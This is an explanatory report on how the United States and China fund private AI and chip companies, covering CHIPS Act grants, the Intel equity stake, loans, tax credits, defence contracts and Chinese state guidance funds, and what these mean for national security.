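# Government Funding of Private AI Companies: International Competition and Its Consequences for National Security

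## What is a government funding race in AI, and who depends on whom?

In a government funding race in artificial intelligence (AI), states increase their support for the private companies that build AI partly because other states do. The support may come as grants, loans, share purchases, contracts, computing power or tax relief. The race centres on frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. States also back the makers of the chips and data centres that these companies need. One motive is to avoid depending on other countries. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes a growing number of governments that see reliance on foreign AI as a serious vulnerability and want trusted suppliers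 at home.

### What counts as a race

The words "partly because" are essential to the definition, since two governments can raise their spending in the same year for unconnected reasons. For example, both may see the technology becoming more useful, or both may face lobbying from their own industries.

Two announcements in early 2025 show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. On January 21, according to the timeline in Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project at the White House. They planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. On March 6, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The dates alone cannot show whether Stargate prompted the fund. The sequence suggests a response, but Stargate was a private joint venture,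 not a subsidy, and six weeks is a short time to design a fund of that size.

A government funding race is different from competition between companies, though people often confuse the two. Large American technology companies build data centres to keep an edge over one another, and they would have reason to do so even if no government spent anything. The phrase "AI race" usually obscures this difference. Bego splits the AI race into separate races to build the most capable models, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. A country could do well at spreading AI without subsidising any developers.

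A state that spends on AI for its own use is not necessarily racing. A defence ministry may buy software because it needs to sort satellite pictures, and a government may build a supercomputer because its university scientists need one. The line between buying a product and supporting its supplier is blurry, since a large order also keeps the supplier in business. A workable test is whether the government gives up a better or cheaper foreign product to buy from a company at home. If it does, part of the price is support for that company.

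### The layers of the industry

A state that is strong in one part of the AI industry may have almost nothing in another. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, divides the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. It helps to split infrastructure further, into chips and data centres with their electricity, because different companies and countries control them.

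Chips do the arithmetic for both training, which creates a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to get answers or actions. According to Stanford HAI, chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. These companies make hardly any of their leading chips themselves. TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's leading AI chips, although it began operating an American expansion in 2025.

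Data centres house and power the chips, and the industry calls the two together compute. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres worldwide can draw 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state uses at its peak. Companies that train models often rent this capacity instead of owning it. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing from Oracle, starting in 2027. Governments also back AI supercomputing clusters. In Europe and Central Asia, the number with state backing rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, though private clusters still hold most of the world's large-scale capacity.

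The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, the trained AI systems. Stanford HAI counts 50 on the list from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Epoch's staff pick the entries by hand, so the list is not a complete count. Companies working alone produced 87 of the year's 95 listed models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

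Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing consent. Other developers keep their models on machines they control and sell online access, which they can withdraw. In 2025, the most common form of release was this kind of access through a programming interface, used for 45 of the 95 models.

Applications are the products people use that are built on top of models, such as Cursor, a coding assistant from the American company Anysphere. CNAS finds meaningful concentration of market power in infrastructure and in models. Most of the questions about dependence arise there.

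### Public and private money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This figure includes venture capital, private equity and other private financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, but not what established technology companies spend on their own facilities. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, gives an estimate of about $420 billion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 by major American companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

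That spending has kept rising. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that the same four companies' capital expenditure is expected to exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what it was two years before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. These totals may not cover exactly the same spending as the $420 billion, so any growth rate calculated from them is rough.

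Adding the investors' money to the technology companies' spending would also count some dollars twice. An AI developer raises money from investors and pays much of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company then uses its income to build data centres.

The federal government's research budget for AI is tiny by comparison. The latest official figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which the White House published in May 2026. Adding the programmes devoted to AI to the AI portions of other computing programmes gives these totals:

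| US fiscal year | Federal AI research and development | Status of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $3.9 billion | actual |
| 2025 | $4.2 billion | estimate, from enacted budgets |
| 2026 | $2.8 billion | the president's request |

The totals include defence research but probably omit secret programmes, which Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* says were left out of the previous year's edition. The drop in 2026 is smaller than it looks because agencies tend to spend more on computing research than presidents request. AI received only about 2% of federal research and development money in fiscal 2025, a total that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* puts at $192.2 billion.

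The big technology companies spent roughly a hundred times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 as the federal government spent on AI research. But this ratio compares construction with science. About half of the federal money went to the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which mainly fund medical and academic research rather than AI companies.

A fairer comparison uses federal contracts and grants. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion of these for AI from 2013 through 2024, but compares that twelve-year total with private investment in 2025 alone. From 2013 through 2024, private investment in American AI companies came to about $471 billion, some 23 times as much. Private investment is still far larger on this measure, but the measure leaves out loans, tax relief and government shareholdings, which can be large. The US government's $8.9 billion stake in the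 chipmaker Intel is about twice the annual federal AI research budget.

Private investment figures are more misleading for China. Stanford HAI counts $12.4 billion of private AI investment there in 2025, about one twenty-third of the American total, but warns that this excludes government guidance funds, which are state-backed funds meant to draw private capital into industries the government has chosen. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private AI investment Stanford HAI records for China from 2013 through 2025.

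### How private companies came to lead

American governments once did much more to lead technological development. Silicon Valley grew out of defence contracting, as Bego recounts, and Cold War military contracts helped to produce semiconductors, satellite navigation and the internet. Nuclear technology was even more state-led. The US government built the bomb first and opened the way for private companies to run civilian power plants only about a decade later, with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

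CNAS contrasts AI with nuclear energy because private companies are leading AI development while they and everyone else are still discovering what the technology can do and what risks it carries. By the early 2020s, the US military was trying to attract companies that had plenty of other customers. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. They saw the Department of Defense as an attractive customer, despite contract rules that Bowne ranks among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

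Direct state investment came back in the West during the 2020s. The US government bought a stake in Intel in 2025, and Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026. The Chinese government, by contrast, has invested actively in AI for more than a decade, partly through state-backed venture funds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Three dependences

One party depends on another when losing it would do serious harm and replacing it would be slow or expensive. This dependence gives the other party leverage. Economists call it hold-up when that party uses its leverage to demand better terms after a deal is made. Government funding of AI involves dependence in three directions.

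**A state depends on its own AI companies.** The US military is the clearest example. Bego describes how armed forces increasingly build commercial language models into systems for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Their AI systems also run on commercial cloud services. Since companies make nearly all the notable models, a military that loses one supplier has to turn to another company or do without. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this a practical concern.

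**AI companies depend on the state for more than money.** The Congressional Research Service notes that Nvidia and its American rival AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the US government in exchange for permission to export. Their dependence came from needing a licence that only that government could grant, not from a subsidy. Other companies rely on the state as a customer or shareholder, and a government can attach conditions to those roles too.

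**A state depends on companies under another state's law.** Britain had one notable model in 2025 and attracted $5.9 billion of private AI investment, about 2% of the American figure. A British ministry that wants the most capable model will therefore usually end up using a foreign one, and the supplier must comply if its home government restricts exports. Britain's £500 million fund (about $675 million) is meant to reduce this reliance. It equals less than 0.25% of private investment in American AI companies in 2025.

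Governments that want to leave this last position often speak of sovereign AI, meaning a state's control over some or all of the AI it relies on. The term is vague unless it specifies which layer the state controls. Through its Stargate partnerships, OpenAI has extended its data centre project to Britain, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and other countries, and Nvidia works with local telecommunications firms on what it calls AI factories. Hosting such a site gives a government some legal authority over the building and its electricity supply, but not control over who designs the chips, or over the model if that also comes from abroad. The United States itself relies on a manufacturer in Taiwan for chips.

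Reducing one of the three dependences can worsen another. A country that replaces several foreign suppliers with a single domestic company escapes foreign law but comes to rely heavily on that company. If the company depends on public contracts to survive, it relies just as heavily on the government. Bego expects this kind of mutual dependence between technology companies and militaries to grow. CNAS warns that if one AI provider becomes too big to fail, the state may lose some of its power to protect its own security interests.

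## How does the United States put public money into AI companies?

The United States gives far more public money to companies that make chips than to companies that develop AI models. Chipmakers can receive grants, loans and tax credits, and since 2025 the government has asked many of them for shares in return. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their direct public income from contracts with government agencies. The forms of support differ in who pays, who loses if things go wrong, and how easily a taxpayer could find the cost:

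| Form of support | Who pays | Who bears a loss | What control the state gains | Whether the cost shows in the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, unless the agency can reclaim the money | Conditions, such as building deadlines | Yes |
| Grant exchanged for shares | Taxpayers, and existing shareholders, who own less of the company | Taxpayers and other shareholders | Votes, often limited by contract | The purchase does, but later gains mostly do not |
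| Loan or guarantee | The government or a private bank | Taxpayers, if the borrower defaults | Loan conditions, sometimes rights to buy shares | The expected loss does |
| Tax relief | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | Mostly the company | Very little | As lower revenue or a refund |
| Purchase contract | The agency that buys | The agency, if the product disappoints | The terms of the contract | Yes, among other purchases |
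| Federal land | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | The terms of the lease | Hardly at all |
| Revenue share for an export licence | The company | The company | Power over the licence | As income |
| Golden share | Nobody | Other owners, if a veto blocks a good deal | A veto over certain decisions | No |
| Export finance | The foreign buyer, often with a federal loan | Taxpayers, if the buyer defaults | A choice of which exports to support | The expected loss does |

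### How much the government has committed

There is no official total for all of this funding. The closest figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the Department of Commerce had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding by July 15, 2026 under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. The report's summary gives $31.5 billion. Commerce had also awarded three companies $6.8 billion in loans. By April it had paid out only $13.1 billion of the direct funding, because companies generally receive the money as they finish stages of the work. Some of these awards have little to do with AI, such as those for magnets and for chips that control electric power.

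Shareholdings are harder to add up. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found no central record of them, and companies not listed on a stock exchange make no public filings, so outsiders keep their own counts. In late October 2026, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 40 stakes, and the Council on Foreign Relations counted 43. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, explains that the higher count includes deals by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests mainly abroad. CBS News, in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, reported 41 as of December 1.

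The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the Trump administration has invested about $30 billion in company stakes, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That total covers mining, steel and oil as well as technology, and Intel alone accounts for nearly a third of it.

### How a grant becomes a shareholding

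Under an ordinary CHIPS Act grant, the Commerce Department and a company agree on an amount, which the department pays out as the company builds and meets milestones. If the company misses the final deadline, the department may demand its money back. Intel had a $7.865 billion agreement of this kind and had received about $2.2 billion of it by August 2025.

That month the two sides turned the unpaid part into a share purchase. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a legal notice to investors, the government would pay $8.87 billion, of which $5.7 billion was the rest of the grant and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to produce secure chips for the military. In return, Commerce would get up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, which was below the market price.

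Some reports, including *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026), put the deal at about $11 billion. That figure includes $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. Intel also counted this money in a press release that called the total an $11.1 billion investment. But the government got no shares for the earlier money, and it gave up its right to reclaim that money or share in the profits from it.

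The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must normally vote as the board recommends, but it can vote freely on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to buy about 5% more of Intel at a fixed price of $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the factories that make chips for other companies, falls below 51%. This gives Intel a reason to keep the factories, because selling them would let the government buy cheap shares at the other owners' expense.

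In exchange, Commerce gave up some control over what Intel builds. GAO found that Commerce removed the milestones Intel had not yet reached and agreed to treat all six projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. Commerce no longer requires the company to report progress on the old milestones.

The stake has done very well as an investment. GAO valued it at $44.6 billion in July 2026, and Ehsan calculated that it was worth $40.6 billion on October 27. Almost none of this appears in the federal accounts. Roytburg, citing research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that budget rules count a share purchase as spending and have little means of recording the returns. The gain also remains unrealized until the government sells.

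Intel may have had little choice about the deal. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) cites board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which say a Commerce lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also contain a warning that "rejection will have consequences", but the full meeting notes remain under seal. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the board and Commerce, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear the case on December 10. If the papers are accurate, this was a clear case of hold-up, because Intel had planned its factories around grants that came with no demand for shares, and the government changed the terms while it still held most of the money.

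### The smaller stakes

Commerce has since usually required companies to give it shares in return for chip research awards. Three of these awards are final, according to GAO. The others began as letters of intent, which set out a planned award before Commerce finishes its checks. *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026) covers the quantum deals, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026) covers the July deals.

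| Recipient | Amount | Stage when reported | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xLight | $150 million | final award | a new light source for printing advanced chips |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | final award | using AI to find materials for chipmaking |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | final award | chips for harsh environments |
| Nine quantum companies | $2.013 billion | letters of intent, May 2026 | quantum computers and factories for their parts |
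| Seven semiconductor companies | up to $874 million | letters of intent, July 2026 | memory, optical links and packaging, largely for AI computing |
| Four companies, two of them fusion developers | up to $389 million | letters of intent, October 2026 | research in chips, materials and energy |

The Congressional Research Service lists the quantum and July semiconductor deals as equity investments, but they are letters of intent, which are less settled. The July deals include funding for AI hardware. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, is to receive up to $300 million to put optical connections beside AI processors, and Kepler is to receive up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, though neither company trains frontier models. Commerce is to take a minority, non-controlling stake in each of the seven July companies, but its announcement gives no percentages.

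The U.S. government sometimes gets shares in companies without spending taxpayers' money. Ehsan reports that under a plan announced in October 2026, Japan will provide up to $21 billion to finance two GlobalFoundries plants in New York state, and the Commerce Department will receive about 4% of the company. Together with an earlier holding, this would bring the government's share to about 7%.

### Loans and guarantees

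With a direct loan, the government lends the money itself. With a guarantee, a private bank lends it and the government promises to repay the bank if the borrower cannot. The bank has little to lose, so it charges the borrower less.

Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan for a data centre. It estimates a 10% chance of default, and expects to recover 40% of the loan by selling the assets if that happens. The expected cost is

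$10 billion × 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = $600 million.

No money leaves the Treasury on the day of signing. Even so, federal credit rules dating from 1990 require the agency to budget for the expected cost in advance. The $600 million is an average of two very different outcomes: nine times in ten the guarantee costs nothing, and one time in ten it costs $6 billion. (The sum leaves out fees, interest and the timing of payments.)

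For the same reason, a small appropriation can support a lot of lending. In the CHIPS Act, Congress provided $6 billion to back as much as $75 billion in loans and guarantees, or 8 cents for each dollar of credit. At the 6% rate in the example, $75 billion of guarantees would have an expected cost of $4.5 billion. If the chance of default were 20% instead of 10%, the expected cost would be $9 billion, more than the appropriation. AI companies and their data centres have a short financial history, so it is easy to misjudge their chance of default, and even a small error is expensive. Several borrowers could also fail at once if demand for AI fell, and the government would then have to decide whether to rescue them.

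The government can also ask for a share of the gains when it lends money. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet factories, gave the Commerce Department warrants worth about $302 million in return for a $1.3 billion loan, and shares in return for a $277 million grant. According to the Washington Examiner's *List*, the Pentagon lent another magnet maker, Vulcan Elements, $620 million and received warrants, while Commerce put in $50 million and received shares.

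### Tax relief

Tax relief involves much less bargaining. A company that builds an advanced chip factory in the United States can claim a federal tax credit of 35% of the qualifying investment if construction begins by the end of 2026. A $10 billion factory could earn a credit of up to $3.5 billion. According to GAO, Commerce officials took the expected credit into account when they set the size of grants, so the credit and the grants partly replace each other.

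The government gets no shares in return for the tax credit and little say over the company's plans. The credit also has no fixed total, so the Treasury loses more revenue as companies build more, without any new vote in Congress.

This credit does not cover AI data centres, but the 2025 tax law that raised it to 35% also helps their owners. The law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it, instead of over several years. This only postpones tax, but that is still valuable to technology companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on such equipment.

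### Contracts with model developers

Model developers have received little from the CHIPS Act. Their public money comes mainly from agencies that buy access to their models. In the summer of 2025, for example, the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Each company earns only what the department orders. If it ordered the full amount from all four, the total would be $800 million, about 0.3% of private investment in American AI companies in 2025.

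With a contract, unlike a subsidy, the government gets something to use. If the product disappoints, the agency can stop ordering it but does not get back what it has spent. The agency has only the control that the contract terms give it, but these terms can matter a great deal, especially when they govern what a military may do with a model. The spending appears in the budget, but usually among an agency's other purchases, so nobody can easily look up what the government pays OpenAI.

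The White House has also discussed taking stakes in model developers but had published no details as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Land and electricity

Data centres need large sites and a lot of power, and the federal government has land and influence over energy projects. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres and power plants. The developers pay for construction and bear most of the risk. The government provides the land, some of it near power lines, and can set conditions in the lease. If the rent is below the market rate, the difference is a subsidy that does not appear in the budget.

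Federal energy loans can help AI companies even when the borrower is a power company. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity to match what its data centres use, so it benefits if the loan gets the reactor running sooner or more cheaply.

### Export licences, golden shares and export finance

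The revenue-sharing arrangement with Nvidia and AMD is the opposite of a subsidy, since the companies pay the government. It dates from August 2025 and covers certain chips sold in China. Press reports put the government's share at 15% of sales. In December, President Trump announced a 25% share for sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

Companies pay the government for access to an export market that it could otherwise close to them. This revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds. The arrangement is also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the payments have to be treated as something other than a tax.

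A golden share gives the government power over a company without either side paying, so the share does not show in the budget. In the American case, the government made a golden share a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in 2025. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters or shifting production abroad. This can lower the company's value if buyers fear the veto.

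Export finance helps foreign customers buy American technology, and an executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to promote such sales. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department works with other departments to choose which packages get priority, and federal lenders can then offer finance. The Export-Import Bank, for instance, can lend to the foreign buyer or guarantee a private loan, with the American taxpayer bearing the loss if the buyer defaults. The American companies get paid at the start, while the buyer repays the loan over years.

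Some exports depend more on government permission than on financing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to Qatar. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Such permission costs the Treasury almost nothing but can be worth more to a chipmaker than a large grant.

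### What the money has achieved so far

The factory grants are mostly on schedule. By April 2026, according to GAO, 11 companies had finished 24 milestones, all before the contractual deadline and about half by the date they had originally expected. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them past the expected date. These figures exclude Intel because its deal was amended. They also don't measure how much the companies would have built without the grants.

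Research spending has gone much worse. Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research. Nearly all of the cancelled money was for Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national research centre. Commerce argued that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. GAO put the damage at no less than two years of lost planning and $64.1 million in closing costs. The newer awards to xLight and others, which give the government shares in return for funding, draw on the same research money. GAO could not tell from Commerce's public information whether or how these awards fit the programmes that Congress required.

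The best evidence on whether public money changes what companies do comes from studying much smaller awards. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, published in Microeconomic Insights, summarises a study of the US Air Force's awards to small businesses by the economists Sabrina Howell, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, with Jason Rathje of the Air Force. The Air Force had traditionally told companies exactly what technology it wanted. In 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need.

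Companies that win awards are probably better than companies that lose, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers compared applicants that scored just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it, since these should be much alike. They used applications from 2003 to 2019 and followed the companies until early 2023. Winning an open award had these effects:

- The chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme, their measure of whether the military adopted the technology, rose by 11 percentage points, or 69% of the average.
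- The chance of raising venture capital rose by 12 points, which was 178% of the average.
- The chance of obtaining patents rose by 9 points, or 79% of the average.

Winning a conventional award improved none of these. It only made the company more likely to win further small-business awards.

The wording of a call seems to matter in itself, apart from which companies apply. The open calls may have attracted better companies, since their applicants were younger and less likely to have worked for the military before. But the difference also held among 507 companies that applied to both kinds of call, and conventional calls did better when they were less narrowly worded.

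Some existing suppliers criticised the change. The Small Business Technology Council, a trade group, objected in *SBTC Comments on AFWERX Working Paper and AF Ventures Year in Review* (2022) that the working paper had not compared open awards with the successful traditional programme. The later study did compare open awards with conventional ones, and the conventional awards compared poorly.

The study is better evidence about contracts than about shareholdings. GAO counted 1,107 open awards in 2020, worth $381 million in total, an average of about $344,000. The government's payment to Intel was more than 25,000 times as large. Private investors can learn from a small award that the military is interested in an unknown company, but Intel was already well known.

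### The argument over stakes

The security argument for public funding is that private investors build too few chip factories in the United States. A factory there may be more expensive than one in Taiwan, but it would be worth far more in a war or blockade, and investors cannot collect most of that benefit. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge logic chips in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* makes a similar case for minerals, where Washington increased its investments after China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025.

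This is a good argument for support, but not for shares in particular, since a grant with deadlines can also get a factory built. The extra argument for shares is that taxpayers should gain when a company they have helped does well. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, has said the Intel stake is "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

Critics doubt that officials can choose companies well. In *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* (Varney, 2026), Steven Kaplan, a professor at the University of Chicago, says that governments usually lack the best information, let politics influence their choices, and do not reward officials for good results. Varney points to Solyndra, a solar company that received $535 million in federal support and went bankrupt, and to Ascend Elements, a battery recycler whose bankruptcy in April 2026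 cost taxpayers nearly $320 million. But private venture investors also expect many failures, and a few bankruptcies cannot show whether a whole portfolio was a mistake. Varney also found no obvious political connections in the battery grants, unlike in another federal programme.

The way the government makes these deals provides better evidence of political risk. The Intel papers describe pressure rather than a search for the best investment. Senator Todd Young, who helped write the CHIPS Act, said the law was never meant to have the government take a large stake in Intel. Roytburg found that, of the agencies that now hold shares, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own them.

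The rise in Intel's share price shows that the government bought its stake cheaply, but not that the supply of chips is secure. The Commerce Department has also dropped the milestones that would have helped it measure progress towards a secure supply. The security case would be even weaker for Nvidia, in which Trump has also talked of taking a stake. Nvidia already dominates its market and has no trouble raising money, so a government stake would not obviously lead it to make more chips in the United States.

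## How does China fund its AI companies, and what has it gained?

China relies heavily on state investment funds that buy shares in companies, a method it adopted about a decade before the US government took its stake in Intel. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) traces this method to a budget reform. In 2014 an amendment to the Budget Law limited how much local governments could borrow, and a separate notice stopped them from setting their own subsidy rates. Local officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so many cities began to buy shares in companies instead of subsidizing them. By the early 2020s, state-backed funds made about 40% of all venture investments in China.

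That figure is based on the number of deals, and the state's role looks larger when measured by money. Yue (2025), in *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits*, puts government funds at more than 80% of the funding in China's primary market, where investors buy stakes directly from companies.

### How a guidance fund works

A government sets up a guidance fund with money from its budget, usually brings in other investors, and has the fund buy shares in companies in the industries it wants to develop. Official documents call the outside money "social capital", which includes money from state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. A fund can therefore raise plenty of social capital even if no private investors take part.

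Most of these funds are limited partnerships, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a government agency typically acts as general partner and can veto investments. National rules issued in January 2025 favour less direct government involvement. The *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) tell governments to choose professional managers by market methods, and to supervise them by tracking investments and appointing observers.

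Government money often passes through several funds before it reaches a company. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion yuan, and a state bank and some private investors supply the rest. The fund's manager then pays 100 million yuan for 10% of an AI company. The city has contributed 20 million yuan of that and indirectly owns 2% of the company, but the manager holds the votes for the full 10%. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money from government funds travelled through other funds, and they had to follow it through four layers to link more than 90% of it to actual businesses.

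### National and local funds

The State Council approves national funds, which are supposed to concentrate on technologies that China cannot yet make for itself. Company registrations and official announcements give these sizes for the main ones:

| National fund | Started | Size | Main target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | chip factories |
| Chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | chip factories, equipment and materials |
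| Chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | AI companies |
| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | 2025 | 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion), a goal | young companies in AI and other advanced technologies |

These fund sizes can't be added together because the third chip fund is an investor in the AI fund, so some of the money would be counted twice. The trillion yuan is also a target that includes money the venture fund has not yet raised from others.

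Local funds are far more numerous, and many must invest a set share of their money in their own region. Cities have used them to lure companies from other cities, which moves jobs around the country without creating new technology. The 2025 rules forbid governments to set up funds for this purpose, encourage them to drop the local investment quotas, and direct each government not to run two funds in the same field. Ouyang and Zhang (2026) report that further rules, issued in January 2026, steer the funds towards national strategies and areas that private investors neglect.

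Still, the local funds reach places that private investors do not. Private venture funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds are spread across the provinces in roughly the same way as AI companies. Local funding matters more in China than elsewhere because restrictions on internal migration make it harder for founders to move to Beijing or Shanghai.

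Local governments also help with running costs. Several cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers, along with smaller sums for the use of models and for training data. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The discount partly makes up for the extra electricity these chips need to do the same work as Nvidia's.

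### Why the totals disagree

Comparisons between China and the United States produce very different results depending on what they count. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* reports several that China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a state-backed investment bank, published in early 2026. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research unit BOFIT, reports another from the research firm Rhodium Group.

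| What is counted | United States | China | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venture capital for AI, 2025 (CICC) | $175 billion | $6 billion | 29 times |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 times |
| Companies' data-centre investment, 2025 (Rhodium) | | | about 10 times |
| Large technology companies' spending, 2025 (CICC) | | | 6 times |
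| Company and government spending on AI, "recent years" (CICC) | $563 billion | $165 billion | 3.4 times |

The American lead is largest for venture capital and smallest when state money and the technology companies' own spending are included. But the last row is also the vaguest, since the years it covers are not given.

Estimates of the Chinese state's share are no firmer. Beraja and colleagues estimate that government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which is more than CICC's total for all Chinese AI spending, public and private. This is probably partly because they define AI companies broadly. They searched the business descriptions of 80 million registered firms for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million AI firms. Only 9,623 of these received money from government funds, although Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture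 Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, gives the impression that all 1.4 million did.

Some totals also count fundraising targets as funding. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that China had set up over 1,800 guidance funds by 2023, aiming to raise $1.52 trillion. Beraja and colleagues counted a similar number of funds, 1,863, but found $912 billion in capital.

### Does state money attract private money?

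Beraja and colleagues found that 4,115 Chinese AI firms had received money from both government and private venture funds. In about 71% of them, the government money came first. The Congressional Research Service has told the US Congress that such investments may serve as signals to private investors.

The 71% figure shows only the order of events. Government funds back firms with less of a track record than private funds do, so private investors might have invested later anyway, once a firm had something to show. The figure also excludes firms that never received private investment. If government investment is a signal to private investors, more often than not they don't follow it. Of the 9,623 AI firms with government money, 5,508, or 57%, had no recorded private venture funding by 2023.

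Beraja and colleagues have better evidence than the 71%. Among firms that got government money first, they found that private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund. The difference was larger among firms that had produced little software, which private investors had less information about. This suggests that private investors learn something from the government's choice, rather than just valuing the cash. They may learn that the firm is good, or that it has political connections. Another possible explanation is that officials who pick firms directly choose ones whose promise is visible to other investors but not in the data.

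Cheng and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect by using the 2014 reform as a natural experiment. The reform most affected cities that had paid the most subsidies, so the researchers compared these with other cities from 2009 to 2021. Government venture investment had followed similar trends in both groups before the reform. Afterwards, a city whose earlier subsidies had been 1% higher relative to the size of its economy made 0.38% more government venture investments, and private funds made 0.35% more investments there.

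This is good evidence that state funds did not push private investors out. It is weaker evidence that they drew them in, because the reform that led cities to set up funds also took subsidies away from companies. Some of those companies may have turned to private investors to replace the lost money. Joint deals between government and private funds also raise both counts, though private funds made more deals without the government as well. The study covers all industries, and government funds lean more towards manufacturing than private funds do.

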